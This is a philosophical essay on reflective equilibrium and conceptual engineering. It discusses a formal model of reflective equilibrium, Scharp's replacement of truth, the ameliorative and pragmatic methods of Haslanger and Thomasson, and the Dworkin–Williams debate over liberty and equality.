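Descriptions of reflective equilibrium tend to be vague about when to revise a principle and when to revise a judgement. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replace these descriptions with rules that a program can follow. Their model starts from a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, together with their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. They may conflict, but she cannot accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool.

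A score combines three measures, each of which is at most 1:

- Account is high if the theory implies her commitments and little else. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one error, and each sentence that it implies but she has no view on counts as 0.3 of an error.
- Systematicity is high if few principles imply many sentences. It equals 1 − ((principles − 1)/sentences implied)², so any theory with a single principle gets the full mark.
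- Faithfulness is high if she still holds her initial commitments. Each one that she drops or reverses counts as one error, while new commitments cost nothing.

With seven sentences and their negations in the pool, account and faithfulness are both 1 − (errors/7)². The square means that a first error costs little and later ones cost more. In the main examples, the weights give:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

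The person begins with her initial commitments and picks the theory that scores best with them. Then she picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. When options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. The process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions.

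A position is a global optimum if no other scores higher for the same initial commitments. A global optimum is also a full equilibrium if the theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

### Two cases: a contradiction and a tie

Beisbart and colleagues give their seven sentences no content, but a dispute over fair pay fits the pattern. Let s1 be the principle that a firm should share everything it gives its workers equally, and s2 the principle that wages should match output. The other five sentences are judgements, and the two principles bear on them as follows:

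| Judgement | If equal shares (s1) | If pay by output (s2) |
|---|---|---|
| s3: Everyone should get the same Christmas hamper | true | open |
| s4: Slow and fast workers on the same shift should earn the same | true | false |
| s5: The owner's nephew should earn nothing extra for being the nephew | true | true |
| s6: Someone who works a double shift and produces twice as much should earn twice as much | false | true |
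| s7: The firm should keep a record of each person's work | open | true |

In case B, the person starts with pay by output and the first three judgements. Pay by output conflicts with these judgements because it implies that slow and fast workers should not earn the same. Minimal change allows two repairs, each of which gives up one side of the conflict, but it needs a ranking to choose between them, whereas the model does not. Equal shares implies all three judgements, so she adopts it as her theory and rejects pay by output. She also comes to reject double pay for a double shift, on which she had no view before. This full equilibrium scores 0.998. The best one built on pay by output scores lower, at 0.992, because she has to give up the judgement about hampers as well as the one about slow and fast workers.

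The contradiction disappears only because of the weights. Once she has adopted equal shares, giving up pay by output lowers her score by 0.10/49 for faithfulness, while keeping it would lower her score by 0.35/49 for account. If faithfulness had the larger weight of the two, she would score higher by keeping both the theory and the commitment that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues accept that how reliably the method removes inconsistencies depends on the weights.

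In case C, she starts with all five judgements and neither principle. Nothing conflicts, so minimal change would leave her alone. But no single principle in the pool implies all five, and using the judgements themselves as a theory takes five principles and scores only 0.82. She does better to look for something simpler, and the process goes like this:

1. She adopts two principles, pay by output and equal hampers. Equal shares plus the keeping of records would score exactly as well, so chance decides.
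2. She brings her commitments into line with this theory, and gives up equal pay for slow and fast workers.
3. She removes equal hampers from the theory. This loses 0.35/49 in account and gains 0.55/49 in systematicity.
4. Since her theory no longer supports equal hampers, she gives up that commitment too. This gains 0.35/49 in account and loses 0.30/49 in faithfulness.

She ends with pay by output as her only principle, at a score of 0.992. If chance had gone the other way, she would have ended with equal shares at the same score, and with the opposite view of how to pay slow and fast workers. Beisbart and colleagues get the same results throughout a region of nearby weights, but the weights used here are close to one edge of it. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12, with the increase taken from systematicity's weight, she would keep her belief about hampers.

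Beisbart and colleagues find these outcomes plausible, but case C looks less plausible once the sentences about pay are filled in. Her five judgements were quite sensible, and the obvious principle that people should be paid by the hour implies all of them except the one about hampers and contradicts none. If the pool contained this principle, it would score higher than either of the others, and she would lose only the judgement about hampers. But the pool is fixed at the start, so she can't think of this principle.

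The same limit prevents the model from introducing new terms. The model treats each sentence as a unit without internal structure, so it cannot represent the step in which Carnap's zoologists introduce "piscis". Somebody could add sentences with a new term to the pool beforehand, but that person would have done the inventive part of the repair. The model makes precise the half of Brun's combined method that adjusts commitments to a theory, but it does not cover the making of concepts.

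A concept's purpose, too, enters the model only through what people supply. Suppose the firm wants a concept of fair pay that will stop its workers from quarrelling. The score does not measure whether a concept does this. Someone could add the sentence "a fair wage is one that workers will accept", but it would count for no more than the sentence about hampers. The model also has nothing like entrenchment, since every initial commitment has the same weight, though Beisbart and colleagues think weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

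The weights of the three measures could also reflect a purpose, but somebody has to choose them. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may set her own. If each person set her own, the model could fit many people's reasoning after the fact, but it would be of little use for advising them.

### How often the process succeeds

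To test whether the step-by-step process finds good positions in general, Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, with the same seven sentences and the same weights. In 95% of the runs it ended at a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria (about 71% of all runs). They then varied the weights at random in their four example cases, again 500 times. Global optima made up 88% of the end points, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria (about 57% of all runs).

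The process can miss the optimum because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments, and reaching the optimum sometimes requires changing both at once. An optimum can fall short of a full equilibrium because a simpler theory may score higher than one that covers every commitment. Both rates measure success by the model's own score, so they support the claim that the process is a good way to raise that score. They don't show that a high score makes a view more justified. The evidence for that is the plausibility of a few small examples.

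The rates also don't carry over to other settings. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants over a broad range of weights and starting points. The results depended so heavily on the set-up, including the weights and the size of the pool, that they drew no general conclusion about how well any of the four models performs. Anyone applying such a program to a real value term would first have to test it on pools of the relevant size and kind.

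### Too conservative or too permissive?

Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seems only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices. Beisbart and Brun, who developed the model with one co-author, answer that it does not require minimal revision. People must stay on the subject, so a theory of promises can't deny that promises have any force. Otherwise they may revise as much as their background theories and the aims of their inquiry require. Case C supports this, since she gave up two of five commitments that did not conflict.

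But large revisions are not enough to answer Brandt, because prejudices that form a coherent system will survive them. In the model's case A, the person starts with only the first three judgements in the table. The principle of equal shares implies all three, so she keeps them and acquires the principle and some further commitments. If the three had been prejudices, she would now have a theory to support them and a few new prejudices. A consistent belief that only men should vote could survive a narrow equilibrium in the same way.

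The reply therefore depends on wide equilibrium, where a theory of how people form their beliefs can discredit some of those beliefs. Beisbart and Brun also require some of the final commitments to be credible independently of their fit with the rest, since coherence can strengthen credibility but can't create it. They leave the question of which commitments have such credibility to theories of perception, memory, testimony and the like. That is reasonable for a general theory of justification, but it means that the protection against prejudice comes from outside the method.

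Other critics, such as Peter Singer and R. M. Hare, have thought the method too permissive, because people can reach different equilibria and each can claim to be justified. Beisbart and Brun see little wrong with this if the people have different aims, background theories or starting commitments. On most accounts of justification, two people with different evidence can be justified in believing incompatible things. Even people with the same aims, theories and starting commitments may reach different equilibria, because nobody can explore every order in which to resolve conflicts and because several positions may be equally good. Physicists face such a choice between rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better by some standards and worse by others.

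Several papers in the *Synthese* collection examine how far people would diverge. Brun and colleagues report that Andreas Freivogel, using the 2021 model, found that one person who repeats the process reaches the same result fairly often but not always. Two people who start from different views seldom reach the same result, but their views do get closer and are much less likely to be incompatible than at the start. Far fewer positions can be equilibria than can be starting points, which counts against the charge that the method can justify anything.

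Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter simulated groups whose members treat one another's verdicts as precedents, and found that better-connected groups were more likely to settle on one principle. Folke Tersman argues that people should not start from judgements that their equals in knowledge and ability dispute. This removes one source of divergence but, as he acknowledges, leaves fewer judgements for choosing between theories.

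The reply to Singer and Hare is convincing as a defence of a theory of justification, but it is less helpful to people who have to repair a shared word. A court needs one rule for what it will call fair, and two equally justified rules leave it with no way to choose, as the three consistent pairs did. In case C the program picks one only by chance, and a defendant whom the court detained under that rule could reasonably ask for a better reason.

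### An alternative to asking what a concept is for

One could try to break such ties by asking which repair best serves the concept's function. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that this can work, because philosophers disagree about functions. They disagree about whether a concept usually has one function or many, and those who agree that one function is primary may disagree about which. The concept of knowledge, for instance, might serve mainly to pick out reliable informants or to signal that an inquiry can stop. If a concept has several functions, one can give them all to a single successor or divide them among several new concepts, as Michael Hardimon did in proposing four concepts to replace that of race.

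Huang proposes using reflective equilibrium instead. A new concept should stay connected to what ordinary people already accept, including their intuitions about cases, common-sense beliefs and use of the word. Philosophers then don't have to agree on what the concept is for before they can test whether a repaired version is still about the same subject.

The proposal has an advantage, since it is easier to find out what people say about cases than what a concept does for them. But continued disagreement about functions shows only that nobody has settled them, not that they are indeterminate. The disagreement also tends to come back when people have to choose which ordinary commitments to give up. Somebody who thinks the concept of fair pay exists to keep the peace among workers will give up the judgement about double shifts more readily than somebody who thinks it exists to reward effort.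 They can agree about every fact of ordinary usage and still disagree about how much weight each commitment should get.

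## Conceptual engineering: rebuild the concept to do its job

The court with three conflicting rules of fairness could keep all of them if it gave up the belief that some score it can obtain is fair. The word "fair" would then apply only to scores that the court can't get or wouldn't want. The judges needed the word to help them choose between real scores, and it would no longer do that.

Many conceptual engineers think this repair has failed. In their view, people keep a concept for what it lets them do, and its rules matter only as far as they help people do it. To make a point-preserving repair, they therefore start from the old concept's purpose and work out which rules would serve that purpose now. The repaired concept may keep most of the old rules or hardly any.

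Death is an example of why rebuilding a concept to do its job is attractive. Thomasson (2021) notes in *Conceptual engineering* that people need the concept of death to determine when doctors may stop treatment and when heirs may inherit. Artificial respiration and organ transplants made the older concept too imprecise for this, although nobody had found a contradiction in it. A hospital that insisted on the old signs of death, such as the end of breathing, would have stayed closer to tradition but had no way to decide whether a patient on a ventilator was dead.

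A conservative can reply that people often know a concept's rules better than its purpose. An engineer who gets the purpose wrong may remove a useful rule, such as Austin's distinction between mistake and accident. That is a good reason to check a proposed purpose against how people use the word. But it doesn't show that a repair is better just because it keeps more rules, since the conservative also values the rule because it is useful.

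### Why Scharp thinks truth is an inconsistent concept

Philosophers have worked out this kind of repair most fully for truth. In his book *Replacing Truth* (2013), Scharp argues that two principles, which apply to every sentence, are constitutive of truth:

- T-In leads from a sentence to its truth. If snow is white, for example, the sentence "Snow is white" is true.
- T-Out leads back again. If the sentence "Snow is white" is true, snow is white.

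Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by T-Out L is not true, which is a contradiction. So L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, so by T-In L is true.

In *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, Scharp (2018) explains that the contradiction alone does not justify replacing the concept. One must also show that the contradiction stops the concept from doing one of its jobs, and that another concept can do that job. One job of truth is to let people endorse claims they can't repeat, as when a juror says that everything the witness said is true. Sentences like L rarely interfere with this use, so Scharp sees no need to replace truth for this purpose.

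He thinks the concept of truth has a problem with its other main job, helping to explain what sentences mean. Many linguists explain the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. A theory of this kind for English has to cover sentences that contain the word "true", including L. The theory then implies that L is true if and only if it is not true.

### Ascending and descending truth

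Scharp's solution is to give each principle a concept of its own. For any sentence p:

- Ascending truth keeps T-In: if p, then "p" is ascending true.
- Descending truth keeps T-Out: if "p" is descending true, then p.

Every sentence that is descending true is also ascending true. Ordinary sentences that are ascending true are also descending true, so for these sentences the two concepts agree and together do what truth did. Scharp calls a sentence unsafe if it is ascending true but not descending true.

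To see how this blocks the paradox, let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, then by T-Out it would not be, so D is not descending true. This conclusion is D itself, but descending truth has no T-In, so we cannot infer that D is descending true. Ascending truth does have T-In, so D is ascending true. D is therefore unsafe, but no contradiction arises.

A linguist can now give each sentence an ascending truth condition and a descending one. For "snow is white" the two are the same, and the theory gives the usual result. They differ only for sentences like L, where the old theory contradicted itself.

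Minimal change would have kept one principle and dropped the other. Scharp objects that neither principle can do the semantic job alone. If linguists gave up T-Out, their concept of truth would become much like ascending truth, and they would still need something like descending truth.

The philosopher Patrick Greenough accepts that point but still appeals to minimum mutilation. He suggests keeping the word "true" and T-In, dropping T-Out, and adding descending truth as a helper, which introduces fewer concepts than Scharp's proposal. Scharp replies that this would take away a concept that works almost everywhere, and that people would immediately invent another like it. It would also require everybody to change how they use "true", whereas his own proposal affects only a few specialists. Similarly, physicists introduced relativistic mass and proper mass but left engineers the Newtonian concept.

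Conceptual engineers can still use the formal tools of minimal change to find candidate concepts, and then choose between them by purpose. Andrew Bacon, another critic, complained that Scharp's axioms for the two concepts are weak and that he gives no guidance on which to add. Scharp answered that we should add whichever axioms make the concepts work best in semantics, and that doing this well would require a complete catalogue of the maximal consistent subsets of the candidate principles. He also suggests using the AGM theory and its relatives to identify possible replacements for a concept.

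### When the job itself has to change

One drawback of the two concepts is that Scharp has to deny that valid reasoning always preserves descending truth. A valid argument can have premises that are all descending true and a conclusion that is only ascending true. He accepts this partly because the philosopher Hartry Field has argued that no theory of truth that keeps classical logic can include the claim that valid reasoning preserves truth.

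Endorsing Scharp's theory causes more trouble. The theory proves that D is not descending true. If a reader endorses the theory by saying that everything in it is descending true, she implies that "D is not descending true" is descending true. But that sentence is D, so she has contradicted the theory.

Scharp answers that no consistent concept could do better. A perfect device of endorsement would meet two conditions. Anyone who applies it to a claim must be committed to the claim, and whenever people can assert a claim, they must also be able to assert that the device applies to it. If "can assert" means "can prove", a theorem that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963 shows that these conditions are inconsistent. Scharp proposes dropping the second, so that people can assert some claims that they cannot endorse indirectly.

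This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the standard for judging the repair. A concept's purpose can be as defective as its rules, and then the engineer has to repair the purpose too. Asking whether the concept still does its old job is a demanding test only if the engineer can't redefine the job whenever a proposal fails. Scharp has a proof that the old job was impossible, but an engineer working on a value term may have only his own opinion that the old purpose was confused.

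Critics also doubt that the replacement concepts can do everything truth is still needed for. Schatz, in *On the Status of Reflection and Conservativity in Replacement Theories of Truth*, proves that Scharp's theory is both consistent and conservative. Conservative means roughly that adding the theory to a mathematical theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. But mathematicians sometimes use truth to prove new things. For instance, by adding a strong enough theory of truth to arithmetic, they can prove that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove by itself. Schatz concludes that Scharp's theory needs amending to reproduce every substantive use of truth. *Irreplaceable truth* (2024) goes further and argues that the two concepts can't perform the tasks Scharp gives them.

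These criticisms are about whether the concepts work, and counting how many old principles survive wouldn't settle them. In *Inconsistency and Replacement*, Eklund is sympathetic to the view that truth is inconsistent, but argues that inconsistency alone doesn't show that the concept needs replacing. Conversely, two concepts might serve some purpose better than one even if the original were consistent. He says one would have to think more about what people need a concept of truth for before accepting Scharp's proposal.

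Scharp and the logician Stewart Shapiro propose in *Revising Inconsistent Concepts* that an inconsistent concept should be replaced when it paralyses valuable projects, and that the replacement should be able to do the old concept's work. They apply this test to two views of truth. Inflationists think truth helps to explain things such as meaning, so they should offer a replacement. Deflationists think it mainly lets people endorse and reject claims, and it is not obvious that they need one. People can therefore agree that the concept of truth is inconsistent and still disagree about whether to replace it, because they disagree about what it does.

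The fairness court passes the first part of the test because its judges can't choose a score. But the test applies only to inconsistent concepts, and people must still decide which projects are valuable. Philosophers who work on social concepts have gone further in both respects.

### Haslanger's ameliorative method

Sally Haslanger calls her approach amelioration. She asks why people need a concept, what it does now, and whether they should be using it, given their legitimate purposes. In a 2000 paper, she proposed that feminists use "woman" for people whom society subordinates because of their real or imagined female bodily features. She meant the definition to expose an injustice and help end it. It implies that a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, which Haslanger accepted because her purpose was to identify the injustice.

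Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that the definition leaves out some trans women and that feminists ought to include them. This criticism is telling because it applies Haslanger's own test, which is whether the definition serves feminist purposes. It does not rely on the definition's departure from ordinary usage, which was already well known.

Her proposal could be any of Scharp's three kinds of reform: revising a concept, replacing it, or correcting false beliefs about what the word already meant. Scharp prefers to read her proposal as a replacement, but her later work defends the view that concepts can be revised.

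*How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger 2019) distinguishes improving people's understanding of what a concept covers from changing what it covers. People who discover that poverty takes different forms at different ages have improved their understanding of the concept. Haslanger's example of changing what a concept covers is marriage. For centuries in the West, marriage was between one man and one woman. It organised intimacy, the care of children and household finances, but it also denied same-sex couples rights that other couples had. Same-sex couples were already living as married before the law recognised them, and so were fulfilling many of marriage's social functions. Haslanger argues that people then had good reason to extend the concept to them.

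She offers this as a possible history and doesn't insist that the meaning of "marriage" changed. Her example shows that a concept can have effects its users should not preserve. Marriage as practised also helped keep women in lower-paid work, and no reformer would regret it if the new concept did this less well. So "preserve the point" has to mean preserving the functions people can endorse. Haslanger says she intentionally offers no algorithm for deciding when or how to ameliorate a concept. She thinks such decisions take judgement about history, politics and the goals at issue.

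### Vargas on moral responsibility

Manuel Vargas takes a similar approach to responsibility in *Building Better Beings* (2013). Many people believe that someone is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Vargas thinks that this belief is part of the ordinary way of thinking about responsibility, and that we have no good reason to think people have such an ability. The problem can be put as three claims:

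1. Nobody is responsible without this ability to do otherwise.
2. Nobody has it.
3. Some people are responsible for what they do.

Any two of the three claims are consistent, so there are again three smallest repairs. Libertarians about free will give up the second claim, sceptics about responsibility give up the third, and Vargas gives up the first.

Vargas's reason is that praise and blame make people better, over time, at recognising moral considerations and acting on them, which he thinks justifies the practice. For this purpose, the people we blame need only be able to recognise the relevant considerations and govern themselves by them, not to escape the laws of nature. Infants and people with severe delusions can't do this, so most of the familiar excuses still apply. Giving up the third claim would keep the same number of beliefs but end a practice that, if he is right, does a great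 deal of good.

Vargas separates the justification of the practice of blame from judgements within it. A judge asks whether the defendant knowingly did wrong and could have responded to the reasons against it. The effects of blame matter only when people ask whether to have a practice with such rules. This avoids the worry that the account turns blame into a kind of training, which could justify blaming an innocent person if that improved everybody else.

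Sceptics have a better reply. Derk Pereboom, for example, would keep many of the forward-looking parts of the practice. He denies only basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame simply because of what they did, and he thinks it was always the main subject of the dispute. Vargas and Pereboom could agree about how to treat almost every offender and still disagree about whether to call any of them responsible. Their disagreement depends on whether basic desert was a belief about responsibility that people could give up or part of what they were asking about.

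### Thomasson's pragmatic method

Amie Thomasson offers a more general procedure. One starts by identifying what is wrong with a concept, then works out what functions the word serves and what functions people want it to serve. That gives a standard for choosing new rules, and the last step is to get people to adopt them. She distinguishes several kinds of trouble, each with its own test of success:

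| Trouble | Example | The repair succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| The concept seems to lead to paradoxes | truth | it removes or explains them |
| The concept does its job badly | "fish" in biology, or death | the new version does the job |
| The concept does a job it shouldn't | racial slurs | people stop drawing the harmful inferences and acting on them |
| People need something new | "homophobia", "website" | the new concept meets the need |

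A repair can pass one of these tests and fail another. The court could remove its paradox by dropping any one of the three rules, but the resulting concept might not help it treat defendants well. Thomasson also allows that nothing may need rebuilding. Once people understand what a word does and what rules it actually follows, the puzzle may disappear. That would be the right outcome if Hedden is correct that fairness never required the three rules.

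Herman Cappelen doubts that the last step is possible. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that a word's meaning depends on its history, on experts and on millions of speakers, in ways that nobody fully knows or controls. Thomasson answers that this picture makes meaning needlessly mysterious. She sees words as cultural artefacts governed by norms of use, and people sometimes manage to change norms. Cappelen's doubt is serious for anyone who wants to change how a whole country uses "woman", but much less so for a court, which can write a definition into its own procedures and require its staff to follow it.

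### Two concepts of a fair score

The court may be better off with two concepts, because it uses risk scores for different things. Suppose it uses one score to decide which defendants to detain before trial and another to decide whom to offer help with housing and work. Take the same two groups of 1,000 people as before, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a score with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

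This looks fair as a way of offering help. It misses a fifth of the people who would reoffend in each group, and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, which matters if places are scarce. The false positive rates differ, at 20% and 5%, but a false positive here is someone offered help they didn't need.

If the court used the same score to decide detention, the false positive rate for each group would be the share of its harmless members who are locked up. A harmless person in one group would be four times as likely to be detained as a harmless person in the other. The court therefore has good reason to require equal false positive rates, and must then give up one of the other two rules.

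Keeping precision equal can have the odd result that the court detains more people from the group with fewer reoffenders. With a precision of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the court would detain 125 people from the group where half would reoffend and 200 from the group where only a fifth would. It would miss 80% of the people who would reoffend in the first group and 20% in the second. Equal error rates avoid this. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 20% in each group, the court would detain 500 people from the first group and 320 from the second. But half of those 320 would not have reoffended, compared with a fifth of the 500, so judges would have to remember that a flag is weaker evidence in the second group.

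The repair could therefore split "fair" much as Scharp split "true". "Fair for detention" would keep the two error-rate rules, and "fair for offering help" would keep equal precision and equal false negative rates. Together the two concepts would keep all three old rules, but the court would no longer have to apply all three to one score.

This works only while the uses stay separate. If a flag sends people to a locked treatment centre, it leads to both help and detention, and the conflict returns. The split also depends on a view about which errors do the most harm. A victims' group might care most about missed offenders and ask why harmless defendants' interests should shape the detention rule. The approach makes that dispute explicit but can't settle it with arithmetic.

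### Does a new concept change the subject?

P. F. Strawson raised the best-known objection to conceptual engineering in 1963, in a discussion of Carnap's explication. He argued that an exact new concept may be useful in science, but it can't solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept it replaces, because it only changes the subject. A defendant who asks whether his detention was fair may likewise feel that the court has changed the subject if it answers that the score was "fair for detention" as the court has defined the phrase.

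Haslanger and Thomasson both appeal to function, though they explain functions differently. For Haslanger, the concept of marriage stays the same when it expands to include same-sex couples, because it puts the larger set of couples in the same place in the social system. She makes a similar point about the metre, which scientists have defined at least six times since 1798. Some of the new definitions slightly altered the length, but it would be odd to say that each one replaced the concept, since each was meant to better provide the stable and convenient unit people wanted.

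The metre is an easy case because everybody knew what it was for. In harder cases, serving the same function doesn't seem to be enough to keep the subject the same. One function of elections is to settle who governs without violence, and drawing lots might do that as well. But someone who redefined "election" to include lotteries would have changed the subject. A defender of the functional test can add other functions, such as giving citizens a choice, until lotteries no longer qualify. But then she seems to be using her sense of what an election is to decide which functions count.

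Cappelen rejects functions as a guide and replies that topics are broader than exact meanings. Two people may draw the line between tall and not tall in slightly different places, yet we can correctly report that both said Ann is tall. A word's meaning can therefore change somewhat without changing the subject, which answers Strawson's claim in its most general form. But Cappelen gives no formula for how much a meaning can change before the topic changes too, so the court can't use his reply to judge whether it has gone too far.

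In "Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics" (2023), Steffen Koch argues that neither notion of a topic explains what philosophers want it to explain. The cases above give his view some support. If redefining "election" is bad, it is because citizens lose their vote or somebody misleads them, and we can explain both harms without deciding whether the topic has changed. When a change does no such harm, as when biologists stopped studying fish in the old sense, it is hard to see why anyone should mind that the subject is new.

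Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett keep the notion of a topic but let what counts as the same topic vary with context, because people care about different things in different conversations. A tailor can treat every definition of the metre as the same unit, while a historian of measurement may need to tell them apart. Haslanger similarly says that whether there has been one concept of the metre depends on what one is asking. I see no conflict between this view and Koch's doubt that a single notion of topic would fit every case.

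### When somebody has asked for the old thing

These replies leave one version of Strawson's objection unanswered. Suppose a woman leaves money to a trust to promote liberty in her town. She and her neighbours use "liberty" to mean freedom from arbitrary arrest and official interference. Years later, the trustees decide that the purpose of the concept is to let people live as they choose, and that a steady income serves that purpose better. They redefine liberty as having such an income and spend all the money on payments, while the police go on arresting people without cause.

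The trustees haven't done what the benefactor asked, even if their concept of liberty is better than hers. They can say that it serves the same function, and people might well report that the trustees and the benefactor were both talking about liberty. Someone who is free to choose her own aims loses nothing by moving to a better subject, but the trustees' authority to spend the money came from a request that used the word in its old sense. The request doesn't cover the new concept just because that concept is more useful.

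This version of the objection doesn't depend on a theory of topics. Koch can accept it, because the trustees' fault is that they broke an undertaking. It also fits McPherson and Plunkett's view, since the benefactor's wishes are what matter in this context.

It also doesn't require the trustees to follow her usage exactly. She may have meant them to promote liberty as people come to understand it better, in which case their task includes some revision. If her request was impossible to carry out, like a request for a score that satisfies all three rules of fairness, they have to change something. But they then need evidence about what she would have accepted, and a good argument for their own concept is not enough.

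Scharp gives his replacements new names and leaves "true" alone, so nobody can mistake one for the other. Haslanger sees an advantage in keeping the old word. If campaigners had asked only for "life partnerships", she thinks, equal rights for same-sex couples would probably have come later, because "marriage" already carried legal and religious weight. That is a good reason for a movement that argues for the change in public to keep the old word, but it gives the trustees a reason to choose a new one, because the weight "liberty" carries in the will would make it harder for anyone to notice that they had stopped promoting what the benefactor asked for.

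## The case for leaving a conflict between values unrepaired

The trustees' new concept of liberty made it easy to overlook that nobody was protecting the townspeople from arbitrary arrest. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about a much more careful proposal by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to define liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. Williams thought people should keep the conflict, because without it they would not see what some of their fellow citizens lose when a government promotes equality.

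The two men argued about this for years, most publicly at a 1998 New York conference on Isaiah Berlin, who had died the year before. Berlin held that liberty and equality conflict by their nature, so that past a certain point people can have more of one only by accepting less of the other.

### Dworkin's interpretive method

Dworkin called liberty and equality interpretive concepts. People agree that each names a virtue and agree on obvious violations, but they argue about what else the virtue requires. They have to settle the argument by interpreting a practice, because they can't settle it with a dictionary or a poll, or by analysing liberty as a chemist analyses gold. For Dworkin, a good interpretation fits the practice by accounting for most of what people already agree on, and justifies the practice by showing what is good about it.

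In *Do Values Conflict?*, Dworkin applies the second test to the definitions that make conflict inevitable. These define liberty as the freedom to do whatever one wishes without interference, and equality as the same wealth for everyone, however they choose to live. To keep wealth equal, a government would have to ban both theft and trade, and both bans stop people from doing what they wish. If a definition captures what is good about a value, something bad must happen whenever people get less of it. Dworkin thinks both definitions fail this test, because nothing bad has happened when the law stops one person from taking another's wallet, or when someone who chose leisure ends up poorer than someone who chose work.

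He proposes two others. Equality holds when differences in people's resources reflect what their choices cost other people. Since talent and luck also make people richer or poorer, the government should tax and redistribute roughly as if everyone had been able to buy insurance against poverty on equal terms. Liberty is people's freedom to use the resources that a reasonably fair system has given them, as long as they violate nobody's rights. On these definitions, a ban on theft takes away no liberty, and equality requires trade rather than forbidding it.

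Dworkin may seem to have simply defined the conflict away. He answers that he chose the definitions because they show what is good about the two values, so a critic has to name something valuable that they leave out. This reply is fair, and in the lecture he claims only to have made conflict unlikely. But in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he defined liberty as the part of people's freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict, which makes conflict impossible. If equality makes a restriction right, the government does no wrong by imposing it, so nobody loses any liberty.

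Dworkin's reasons for wanting values to cohere were mainly moral. If liberty and equality conflict, a government will sometimes wrong some of its citizens whatever it does. He accepted that individuals may face such choices in their own lives, but hoped a state could avoid them. He also valued coherence among concepts for its own sake, and would have chosen the definition without the conflict over an otherwise equally good one with it. And he noticed that politicians use the supposed conflict as an excuse for neglecting the poor. They say taxes take away people's own money, although what counts as a person's own money depends partly on the tax system.

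### Williams and the closed schools

Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, finds two objections in Williams's replies. One is that any human society will need some values that conflict. Dworkin could grant this and still ask why liberty and equality must be among them.

The other objection starts from what people care about. They have a use for a concept of liberty because they don't want to be in somebody else's power or to have others obstruct them. Redefining the word does not change that concern. Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, similarly argues that Dworkin puts coherence first and so risks neglecting what people care about in these values.

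Williams's example is a government that closes nearly all private schools to give children equal opportunities. If the government is right to do so, then on Dworkin's definition the parents who had chosen those schools have lost no liberty. Williams thinks that parents could accept the decision as rightful and still reasonably resent it as a loss of liberty. If their concept of liberty doesn't allow this complaint, they lose a way of asking for compensation or a change in the law. Their opponents lose something too, because they can only reply that the parents have misunderstood the word. Williams thinks this reply is disrespectful, and also imprudent, since a democracy depends on the losing side accepting its defeats.

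Williams held that nobody can object in the name of liberty to a restriction that every political order needs, such as the ban on murder, so he did not return to the definition that Dworkin had rejected. Dworkin's wallet example therefore doesn't count against Williams, since every political order presumably needs a law against theft too. But Williams would take a sincere and informed complaint as enough to show a loss of liberty, provided it is consistent with accepting some political order. How much the loss matters is a separate question, which he left to political debate.

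A defender of Dworkin can answer part of this. Dworkin's rights include some that courts don't currently recognise, so parents who think the government was wrong can still say that it violated their liberty. Only parents who think it was right have to give up that complaint, and even they can say that they have lost some freedom. Williams would reply that this treats them as people who merely didn't get what they wanted, when they have lost something they value on principle. The two philosophers could agree that the government violated nobody's rights and still disagree about whether it should acknowledge a loss of liberty.

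A harder case for Williams is a restaurant owner legally required to serve black customers. Suppose he accepts the state's authority and sincerely says that the law has taken away some of his liberty. By Williams's conditions he seems to be right, though his complaint may deserve no weight. Dworkin can say that the owner has lost nothing he had a claim to, and many people will prefer that answer. They can still side with Williams about the schools, but then they are judging which complaints deserve recognition, and sincerity alone can't settle that.

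### Precision and the concept of a person

Building on Williams's objection, Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why people should let a proposed new concept guide what they think and do. In logic and formal semantics, "because it is consistent" can be a good answer, since people there want consistency above all. Scharp's two concepts of truth may be justified for that reason. Elsewhere that answer may be irrelevant. Queloz borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to someone who asks for a knife to cut bread and won't be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper.

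Queloz's example is the concept of a person. The ordinary concept is vague and combines self-consciousness, agency and a claim to respect, which come in degrees. The philosopher Michael Tooley made it precise in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), arguing that only a being with a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences has a serious right to life. Newborn babies have no such concept, so on his account killing one need not violate a right to life. Queloz replies that people have little reason to want a more precise and systematic concept if it has this consequence.

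He is right that precision alone gives nobody a reason to accept Tooley's conclusion. But Tooley also argued that a right protects something its holder can want, and that a newborn can't want to go on existing as the same self. People who reject the conclusion must either find a fault in this argument or trust their revulsion, which has misled people before. Vagueness also causes problems when somebody must draw a line, as hospitals found with the concept of death.

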